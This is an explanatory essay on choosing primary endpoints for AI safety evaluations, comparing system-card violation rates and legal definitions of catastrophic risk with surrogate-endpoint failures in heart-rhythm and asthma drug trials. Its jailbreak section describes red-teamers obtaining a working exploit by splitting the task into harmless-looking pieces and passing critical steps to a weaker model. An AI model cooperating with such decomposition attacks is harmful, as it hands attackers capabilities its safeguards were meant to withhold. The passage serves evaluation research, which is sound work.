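# Choosing primary endpoints for AI safety evaluations when mild and severe harms diverge

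## What AI safety evaluations count, and why

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when someone asks it for help with something harmful, tries to trick it, or leaves it to work alone with powerful tools. Developers run these tests before they release a model, outside groups run more, and the developer publishes the results in a document called a system card. Evaluators usually give the model a set of prompts or tasks, have a grader (often a second AI model following written rules) mark each response as acceptable or not, and report the share that failed.

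Companies deciding whether to release a model, and governments deciding whether to restrict one, usually worry most about severe harms such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid. No such harm occurs during a test of a few thousand prompts, so evaluators count more common failures, and decision-makers use those counts to judge the risk of the severe harms. Medicine faced this problem long before AI did, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from clinical trials.

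A clinical trial's *primary endpoint* is the one outcome, chosen in advance, by which researchers judge the treatment. Researchers testing a heart drug might choose death within a year, and record blood pressure and hospital visits as secondary information. They choose early because a trial that measures twenty things will often show an improvement in one of them by luck, and they might be tempted to pick that one afterwards. Similarly, the primary endpoint of an AI evaluation is the one result, chosen in advance, by which evaluators judge the model.

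A *mild violation* is a frequent failure that breaks a rule but does little harm by itself, such as an answer about drug use with more practical detail than the developer's policy allows. A *severe outcome* is the rare, serious harm that the decision is meant to prevent. Evaluators can see a mild violation in the model's text, but a severe outcome happens in the world and usually requires a person with bad intentions, some materials and a series of successful steps after the model has answered.

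The *violation rate* is the share of test prompts or tasks on which a model breaks any rule, however slightly. Developers publish it under several names. The *harmless response rate* is 100% minus the violation rate. In tests with an adversary, the *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on what counts as one attack. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same model if one counts each attempt as an attack and the other counts each series of up to 100 attempts.

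### One model, two kinds of result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows how developers use these measures. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is public and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards relaxed. For the tests of harmful requests, Anthropic switched off the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the figures describe the underlying model.

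In the basic, single-turn test, each trial is one request and one reply. Anthropic sent harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm. It ran the test once through the programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything) and once with the system prompt used in claude.ai, its consumer product.

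| Share of harmless responses | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 96.34% (± 0.16) |
| With claude.ai's instructions | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of requests and Opus 5, the company's previous release, on 3.7%. Fable 5.1's failure rate was about 43% higher, and the margins of error do not overlap. An evaluator who had chosen this rate in advance as the primary endpoint would have to conclude that Fable 5.1 was less safe than Opus 5.

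The failures themselves look less alarming. Most of the gap came from the illegal-substances area, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one scenario, it withheld an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively to see a wider variety of possible failures, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

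On claude.ai the order of the two models reverses. There Fable 5.1 failed on about 0.5% of requests and Opus 5 on about 1.5%. Nothing about the models had changed except the text placed in front of the conversation, so a violation rate belongs to a model in a particular setting and cannot stand for the model in general. (The comparison without a system prompt is also slightly uneven, since Anthropic averages Opus 5's results with and without its extended reasoning, while Fable 5.1 always reasons first.)

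A model's score can also change from one report to the next. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 98.51% on claude.ai for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. The September card reported 99.54% for the same model, which cuts its failures by about two-thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to the evaluation. A one-point change from updates alone is a concern when the headline gap between two models is 1.7 points. The July card also reported a lower score for Opus 5 than for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, without a system prompt (96.34% against 97.46%), again mainly because of over-detailed answers on drugs and eating disorders.

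A model can raise its harmless response rate by refusing every request, which would make it useless, so Anthropic also reports an over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects that the model declines. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 declined none of these requests and Opus 5 declined 0.09%. On claude.ai, the rates were 0.34% for Fable 5.1 and 0.47% for Opus 5. Some of Fable 5.1's extra violations may occur because it refuses less often, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

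The same card contains a result much closer to a severe outcome. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity. The critical grade covers techniques that are easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a model that gives an attacker a large advantage. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Opus 5, or Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore had a worse violation rate than Opus 5, but the two models did not differ in the number of critical jailbreaks found.

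These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the tests differed. The jailbreak testing covered cybersecurity and ran against the full product with its safeguards on, while the harmful-request test covered 16 areas with the production safeguards off. In the jailbreak testing, one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software exploits. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and giving the critical steps to a second, weaker model. This is evidence of what capable people could do in 74 hours, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

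Fable 5.1 also slipped on serious matters. In multi-turn tests, where a simulated user works towards a harmful goal over a whole conversation, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 without a system prompt did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. The company's policy experts read the transcripts and judged that the model still declined the most dangerous operational steps, even where it engaged further than they would have liked. The overall single-turn rate does not reflect the multi-turn results or the experts' judgement.

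### The outcomes that decisions name

Legislators have written down what they want to prevent, and it looks very little like a list of over-detailed answers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, defines *catastrophic risk*. In the copy of the law published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done one of three things:

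- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. Advice on safer injection would very likely fall outside the definition for that reason alone, regardless of the 50-person threshold. The definition does not include a violation rate. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their assessments of catastrophic risk when deciding whether to deploy a model.

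European law is broader. The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the European market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories also commit to deciding whether to go ahead with a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable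 (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*).

California's definition requires a single incident that causes casualties or financial damage. The European definition does not, and because it takes reach into account, frequent small harms could in principle qualify if they affected enough people. Severity still matters in Europe, because the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A violation rate estimates only the probability unless evaluators also account for severity, for instance through severity weighting, which scores one severe failure as many mild ones.

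Developers know this and do not decide everything by the violation rate. Anthropic assesses the worst risks separately, under a policy that sets capability thresholds. For Fable 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held the second judgement "with some uncertainty". These conclusions come from capability tests and expert opinion and are hard to express as a percentage. The violation rate is much easier to quote and to compare between releases, so it can become a primary endpoint without anyone having chosen it.

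### The arithmetic of rare events

If severe outcomes are what matter, the obvious proposal is to count those instead. Statistics makes that very expensive. Suppose a model fails in some serious way with probability *p* on each trial, and evaluators run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the answer is

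*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower that bound to one in a million, evaluators need about three million trials with no failures.

Comparing two models costs more. The standard formula for the number of trials per model, when the true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

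The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits how often evaluators announce a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 2,300 trials per model for rates of 2% and 1%, and about 23.5 million per model for rates of two in a million and one in a million.

| Failure rate of the safer model | Clean trials needed to bound the rate at this level | Trials per model to tell it from a model twice as bad |
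|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 23.5 million |

In the lower rows, distinguishing a model from one with twice its failure rate takes enough trials to expect about 24 failures from the better model and 47 from the worse one, whatever the underlying rate. The rarer the failure, the more trials that requires. By the same formula, detecting the gap between Fable 5.1 (5.3%) and Opus 5 (3.7%) without a system prompt takes about 2,400 prompts per model. That is around 22 prompts for each combination of 16 policy areas and seven languages, which any large developer can run.

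At the bottom of the table, grader errors are an obstacle as well as money. Even a very good grader might wrongly flag one harmless response in a thousand. Over 23.5 million trials, that would produce about 23,500 false alarms, mixed in with the 24 real failures. People would have to check the flagged responses by hand, or the evaluators would need a far more accurate grader.

The bounds also hold only for trials like the ones in the test. Gray Swan, another of Anthropic's contractors, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and got useful information for none of them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the attacker's success rate for questions drawn in the same way and attacked with the same tool. Real attackers look for weaknesses rather than drawing questions at random, and they reuse the ones they find.

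Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, made a more general version of this objection about capability tests. They argued that a success proves a model can do something, but a failure is poor evidence that it cannot. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. More trials under the first set-up would have narrowed the margin of error around 5%.

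In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues require a result to be both accurate within the test and a fair proxy for behaviour outside it. They list large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show accuracy within the test. A test of mild violations can meet this first requirement fairly easily. The second is harder to meet, and a larger sample doesn't help.

### Other reasons to count mild failures

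Besides being convenient, the violation rate includes some harms that matter a good deal to the people they reach. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations without a system prompt, and in 94% on claude.ai. The weaknesses that the company's experts described included a tendency to imply that self-harm works as a way of coping. No such conversation could come near California's definition of a catastrophe, but a bad reply might be very serious for a person in distress. "Mild" describes how much harm a typical failure does by itself, and a pooled rate will always include some atypical failures.

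Small harms also add up. A violation rate of 1% on 100 million sensitive requests is a million violations, and if one in a thousand of those leaves someone worse off, that is a thousand people. A developer can reduce that total by reducing the rate, and can demonstrate the reduction with a test of ordinary size. For decisions about everyday product quality, or about whether a model is suitable for teenagers, the violation rate in the relevant area may be the right primary endpoint.

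The remaining argument is that frequent failures give early warning of rare ones. Safety engineers in many industries investigate near misses for this reason, and Samwald and colleagues built the idea into the code. They define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and they list near misses among the reasons a developer should reassess its whole safety framework. This definition excludes failures that could not have led to a serious incident, and it is not obvious that an over-detailed answer about injections could lead to a biological weapon.

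Barnett and Thiergart doubted that a less dangerous capability will reliably appear early enough to warn of a more dangerous one. The two may appear together, or the gap between them may be shorter than the interval between tests. Their argument was about capabilities, but a similar problem applies to how often models break rules. A count of mild failures warns of severe ones only if both have the same causes. A model that is poor at recognising bad intent might answer too freely about both drugs and pathogens, so the common failure would be a useful signal of the rare one. But if a model answers too freely because its training favoured harm-reduction advice for drug users, its violation rate could double without changing the risk of a severe outcome.

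## Heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed the warning sign and raised deaths

In the 1980s, cardiologists had good evidence that extra heartbeats, which are common and mostly harmless, gave early warning of a fatal event in heart attack survivors. These beats start too early in one of the heart's lower chambers, and patients often don't feel them. But survivors who had them died about four times as often as those who didn't, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Maloney (1989) noted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the link did not depend on how well the heart pumped.

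Doctors inferred that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would prevent sudden deaths. The number of extra beats became a *surrogate endpoint*, an easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats better than older drugs and had fewer side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*) and encainide in December 1986 (Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter). The labels covered life-threatening rhythm disorders and milder ones with symptoms, if the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed a known risk of making the rhythm worse.

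No trial had shown that either drug saved lives, and earlier trials of similar drugs had found no reduction in deaths. Doctors prescribed both drugs widely anyway, including to patients with no symptoms. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

### A trial that counted deaths

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether suppressing the beats saved lives. The primary endpoint was death from arrhythmia (a disturbance of the heart's rhythm), and secondary endpoints included death from any cause. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths. They expected a benefit, so they planned to test only for improvement (a one-sided test). An independent safety board asked for stronger evidence of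 benefit than the investigators had proposed and, before it saw any results, added an advisory threshold for harm.

Patients could join if they had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and had few or no symptoms from them. During a run-in period, doctors tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and the still unapproved moricizine) on each patient in random order and counted the extra beats with a portable recorder. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited had entered it. The investigators randomly assigned each of them to either the drug that had reduced their extra beats or a matching placebo.

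The run-in made this an unusually direct test of the surrogate. Everyone in the main trial had already responded to a drug, by the measure doctors were using. If suppressing extra beats prevented deaths, these patients should have benefited.

In September 1988, the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, with about 570 patients in each. It had chosen to view the results under coded labels, so it didn't know which group was taking the drugs. Only about 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, and the board let the trial continue. DeMets and Friedman point out that 19 against 3 would have crossed the threshold for harm, but late reports from the clinics changed the count for that date to 22 against 10, which would not have crossed it. By early 1989 the gap had grown, and the board found out which group was taking the drugs. In April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide,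 after only 15% of the planned number of events had occurred.

The trial investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gave the first figures. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to suppress, caused 33 deaths and cardiac arrests in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the final figures.

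| Deaths and cardiac arrests in the final count | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| From causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Doctors resuscitated eight of these 89 people, seven of whom were taking a drug. After one year, 95% of the placebo group and 90% of the drug group were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). That is roughly one extra death for every 20 patients treated for a year.

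Echt and colleagues also found that the drug and placebo groups had similar rates of non-fatal fainting, angina, heart failure, heart attacks and rhythm disturbances. Like extra beats, any of these more common, less serious events would have misled the investigators as an endpoint, because the drugs would have looked no worse than placebo.

Moricizine stayed in the trial because it had few events and a slight trend in its favour. The investigators now compared it with placebo during the two-week run-in as well, because deaths during the first run-in had seemed too frequent and there had been no placebo group. In the new run-in, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped this part too, in 1991. The first trial's figures may therefore understate the harm from encainide and flecainide, since patients the drugs killed during the run-in never reached the main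 comparison.

Sales of encainide, flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75% after the trial. It is still uncertain how many people the drugs had killed in ordinary use. A congressional subcommittee chairman cited an informal survey of cardiologists that put the number at up to 3,000, and Thomas Moore alleged in his book *Deadly Medicine* that the toll was comparable to that of a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease. The death rate fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, even while the drugs were popular. This ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

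The national figures showed no sign of the harm that a trial of 1,500 people found in under two years, but they don't rule out a few thousand deaths in total. Sales of the broader drug family did not grow in those years, so the new drugs probably replaced older ones, whose effect on survival was also unknown.

### Predicting death and preventing it

The extra beats did predict death, and the trial gave no reason to doubt that. But doctors wanted to know how a patient's risk would change if a drug removed the beats, which they couldn't infer from the prediction alone. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers doesn't prevent cancer. Damage to the heart muscle might likewise cause both extra beats and sudden death, in which case a drug could stop the beats without reducing the risk of death.

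The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate would have to do to replace the true outcome in a trial. A test that finds no effect of treatment on the surrogate should be a valid test for no effect on the outcome. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, gives the conditions in symbols. Let *T* be the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. Then two things must hold:

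- P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*), meaning that the surrogate carries information about the outcome;
- P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*), meaning that once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

Extra beats met the first condition easily, but the second is much stronger. If it holds, the death rate under a treatment is

P(*T* | *Z*) = Σₛ P(*T* | *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*).

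The treatment appears only in the last term, so it can change the death rate only by changing patients' levels of the surrogate. Encainide and flecainide moved patients from many extra beats to few. Deaths more than doubled, when they should have fallen if having few extra beats meant a lower risk. The drugs must therefore have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

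In an AI evaluation, Prentice's second condition would require any two models with the same violation rate to carry the same risk of a severe outcome, however their developers had trained them. Few measurements in medicine meet a standard that strict. Checking the condition also requires data on the true outcome, which researchers had hoped to avoid collecting.

Thomas Fleming and DeMets classified the ways a surrogate can fail in a 1996 paper, and DeMets reproduces their diagram. In the simplest case, the marker isn't on the causal path, like the stained fingers, so changing it does nothing for the patient.

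A marker can also track only one of several causes of the outcome. Someone who has had a heart attack may die of a disturbed rhythm, another heart attack or a failing heart. A drug that acts only on rhythm doesn't reduce the other risks, so its benefit is smaller than the change in the marker would imply.

Sometimes a treatment helps in a way that the marker doesn't capture. Maloney noted that beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently by some means other than reducing extra beats. Doctors who judged them by extra beats would have undervalued them. In a trial of tight blood-sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes, small defects in the vessels of the eye at first seemed to get worse, but longer follow-up showed less visual impairment and less need for laser surgery. Doctors who judged the treatment early by those defects would have rejected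 something that helped preserve sight.

Finally, the treatment may have effects of its own that are unrelated to the disease. This is the failure that can turn an apparent benefit into harm. Something like it must have happened with encainide and flecainide, because a marker that wasn't on the causal path would explain why the drugs failed to save lives but not why they killed people.

Echt and colleagues wrote in 1991 that the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown. In their data, the groups had similar numbers of new heart attacks, but 11 patients on the drugs died of a heart attack with shock, against 3 on placebo. This fits Maloney's 1989 suggestion that the drugs might make a fatal rhythm more likely when the heart was already short of blood. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, attributes the deaths to poor blood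 supply and scarred muscle. Only 19% of the trial's patients had undergone a catheter procedure to open their arteries, and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery.

That explanation would also limit what the trial proves. Doctors later avoided flecainide in many kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation. A trial's result applies only to the kind of patients it studied, even when the trial counts deaths.

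### The surrogate paradox in numbers

Statisticians call the worst case the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*). A hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows how all three can be true.

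| Group | Patients with many extra beats | Patients with few extra beats | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 600, of whom 60 die (10%) | 400, of whom 10 die (2.5%) | 70 |
| Drug | 200, of whom 60 die (30%) | 800, of whom 60 die (7.5%) | 120 |

The drug cuts the number of patients with many extra beats from 600 to 200 but raises deaths from 70 to 120. Checking whether extra beats predict death doesn't reveal this harm. In both groups, patients with many extra beats are four times as likely to die as patients with few. When the groups are pooled, 15% of patients with many extra beats die, against about 6% of those with few.

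An analyst who knew only the placebo group's death rates and the drug's effect on extra beats would have predicted 40 deaths on the drug (10% of 200 plus 2.5% of 800). The prediction fails because the drug also triples the risk of death at each level of the marker. If the drug multiplied the risk by *k* instead, there would be 40*k* deaths, and it would do net harm whenever *k* was above 1.75. The analyst needs data on deaths among people on the drug to estimate *k*, because counting extra beats can't determine it, even in a million patients.

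The example favors the marker by assuming that suppressing the beats lowers the risk. If the beats were only a sign of damaged muscle, suppressing them would prevent none of the 70 deaths, and any added risk would make the drug harmful.

Researchers are still working out when they can exclude the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from criteria derived by Chen and colleagues in 2007 to conditions for avoiding the paradox published by Hsiao and colleagues in 2026. One difficulty is permanent because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe how the drug changed both the marker and the outcome in the same person. Researchers have to make assumptions about how each patient would have fared on the other treatment or, as Liu and colleagues propose,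 plan for the worst case that the data allow.

### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate that works. Regulators approve drugs that lower it without waiting for evidence that each one prevents strokes. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), consider it validated for trials of blood-pressure drugs. They also accept cancer recurrence or death as a substitute for survival in trials of one family of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery.

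The evidence for such surrogates differs from the evidence for extra beats, where doctors had only comparisons between patients. *Proxy Praxis* (Institute for Progress, 2025) explains that Prentice's conditions proved too rigid because a treatment rarely acts entirely through one measurement. Researchers now mostly pool many randomised trials and check whether the treatments that changed the surrogate more also changed the true outcome more. This property is called *trial-level surrogacy*, and evaluators could in principle test for it in AI by comparing changes to models instead of drugs.

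Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is another successful marker. It measures the virus that causes the disease, and pooled analyses of drug trials in the 1990s also linked larger falls in viral load during treatment to a lower risk of AIDS and death. Counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, were less reliable. In a trial of 467 patients that DeMets describes, two drugs differed clearly in their effect on CD4 counts after two months, but 157 patients on one drug and 152 on the other went on to develop AIDS or die.

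Validating a surrogate endpoint takes a long time, and the validation may not carry over to a new kind of treatment. In December 2025, the FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials, after a project that began in 2013 and pooled decades of existing trials. In an older trial of 202 women, sodium fluoride had raised bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. A researcher testing a new osteoporosis drug has to judge whether it acts more like the drugs in the pooled trials or more like fluoride. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate can fail even for another drug in the same class, if that drug has unintended effects.

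Refusing surrogates can also leave patients without useful drugs for years, because trials must then wait for deaths. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that each year cut from a drug's route to market raises private research investment by 7% to 23%. The institute advocates faster trials, but it also reports that the evidence for many current surrogates is thin. A 2024 review examined 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, no published meta-analysis had compared treatment effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong links.

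### Tumour measurements and survival

Cancer researchers rely on surrogates more than most, and these surrogates have a poor record. The usual ones are response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies). The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA had carried out for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

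DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The correlation between a drug's effect on the response rate and its effect on overall survival was 0.57. For progression-free survival, the correlation was 0.42, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.81, so it could be a good surrogate for overall survival or a nearly useless one. These were mid-stage trials, which are often small, and chance differences in small trials can hide a real relationship.

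DeMets and colleagues also offer a biological reason for the weak correlation. Within a trial, patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours don't. But checkpoint inhibitors can keep affecting the cancer long after the first scans, and early shrinkage doesn't measure those later effects, so a researcher who relied on the scans might abandon a drug that prolongs life.

Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then withdrew that approval after later trials found that patients on it did not live longer.

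## An asthma drug and a dengue vaccine: mild and severe events moving apart

Extra heartbeats and sudden death are different kinds of event, so it may not be surprising that a drug could reduce one and increase the other. In asthma and dengue, the mild and severe outcomes are degrees of the same illness. This is closer to AI, where an over-detailed answer and a dangerous one are both failures to withhold something. One might expect the mild outcome to be a good guide to the severe one in these diseases, since whatever prevents mild illness should usually prevent severe illness too.

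### An inhaler that eased symptoms

In asthma, the airways narrow because the muscle around them tightens and their lining becomes inflamed. Salmeterol, an inhaled drug from the early 1990s, relaxes the muscle for about 12 hours. It belongs to a group called long-acting beta-agonists. Older short-acting drugs relax the muscle for a few hours, and inhaled steroids treat the inflammation.

The long-acting drugs worked well by everyday measures. In *Regular treatment long acting beta agonists versus daily regular treatment short acting*, Walters, Walters and Gibson found that patients on long-acting drugs could blow out air 33 litres a minute faster in the morning than patients on short-acting drugs. The patients on long-acting drugs also had fewer symptoms by day and night and needed their rescue inhalers less.

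The first sign that salmeterol might be dangerous came from a British trial of more than 25,000 patients. According to *Beta-Adrenergic Agonists*, a smaller share of patients on salmeterol dropped out because of worsening asthma, but patients on the drug were about three times as likely to die of asthma. There were so few deaths that the difference could have been due to chance.

GlaxoSmithKline, which makes salmeterol, ran a larger trial in the United States from 1996 to 2003. *The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (SMART; Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) reported the results. The investigators randomly assigned 26,355 people to 28 weeks of salmeterol or placebo, on top of their usual treatment. The primary endpoint was a *composite endpoint*, one count that pools events of different severity. It combined respiratory deaths with respiratory emergencies in which a patient needed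 a breathing tube and a ventilator.

The investigators calculated that they needed 238 such events to rule out a 40% increase in risk. They planned for 30,000 patients, then doubled the target when events turned out to be half as common as expected. The interim results did not meet their criteria for stopping the trial, but GlaxoSmithKline stopped it after only 86 events, citing preliminary findings in African American patients and difficulty with recruitment.

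| Patients with each outcome in SMART | Salmeterol (13,176) | Placebo (13,179) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any respiratory cause | 24 | 11 |
| Death from asthma (included in the row above) | 13 | 3 |
| Life-threatening event without a respiratory death | 26 | 25 |
| Primary endpoint | 50 | 36 |

The relative risk for the primary endpoint was 1.40 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.14), so the trial did not show a difference on that endpoint. For death from asthma, the relative risk was 4.37 (1.25 to 15.34). The third row, which subtracts the deaths from the primary endpoint, shows that non-fatal emergencies were equally common in both groups. Combining them with the deaths diluted the difference, which can happen even when every event in a composite is severe.

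The choice of endpoint also affected what the trial seemed to show about race. Among African American patients, 20 on salmeterol and 5 on placebo reached the primary endpoint, compared with 29 and 28 among white patients. This could suggest that the drug was dangerous only for African Americans. However, there were more asthma deaths on salmeterol than on placebo in both groups, 7 against 1 among African Americans and 6 against 1 among white patients, though these numbers are far too small to be conclusive.

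As in the British trial, patients on salmeterol stayed in SMART longer before worsening asthma made them drop out. An evaluator who used time to such a dropout as the primary endpoint would have judged the drug safer than placebo.

Sixteen asthma deaths are still weak evidence. When Nelson and colleagues included the six months after treatment, the count became 15 against 6, and the confidence interval just included no effect. Most of the imbalance arose in 1998, for reasons they could not explain. The British result makes chance a less likely explanation, and so does a pooled analysis of 19 trials with 33,826 patients. That paper, *Meta-analysis*, reported that long-acting beta-agonists more than doubled the odds of an asthma attack requiring hospital admission. Admissions are much more common than deaths, and they revealed a danger that symptoms did not.

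The usual explanation is that salmeterol relieves the tightness patients notice but leaves the inflammation untreated. Patients who feel better may also stop taking their steroids. In SMART, among patients not using inhaled steroids at the start, 9 on salmeterol and none on placebo died of asthma. Among those using them, 4 on salmeterol and 3 on placebo died of asthma. *New approach to intermittent and mild asthma therapy* reports that experts took this as support for prescribing salmeterol only with a steroid. But Nelson and colleagues had split the patients this way after seeing the results, and they wrote that the comparison was not adequate to draw conclusions.

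### Testing the safer combination

In 2010, the FDA required the four manufacturers of long-acting beta-agonists to compare a steroid plus one of these drugs with the steroid alone. Stempel, Raphiou and colleagues (2016), who ran GlaxoSmithKline's trial, explained that they included hospital admissions in the primary endpoint, along with breathing tubes and deaths, because asthma deaths are rare in trials. Among their 11,679 patients, 34 on the combination and 33 on the steroid alone had at least one of these events, and nobody died of asthma. AstraZeneca also reported its results in 2016 and Merck in 2017, while Novartis ended its trial early after withdrawing its drug from the US market.

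Busse, Bateman and colleagues (2018) combined all four trials, with 36,010 patients. Their primary endpoint was stricter and left out hospital admissions. Only four patients reached it. Two died of asthma, both on the combination, and three needed a breathing tube, including one of those who died. When hospital admissions were included, 119 patients on the combination and 108 on the steroid alone had a serious event, almost always an admission. The combination reduced asthma attacks by 17%.

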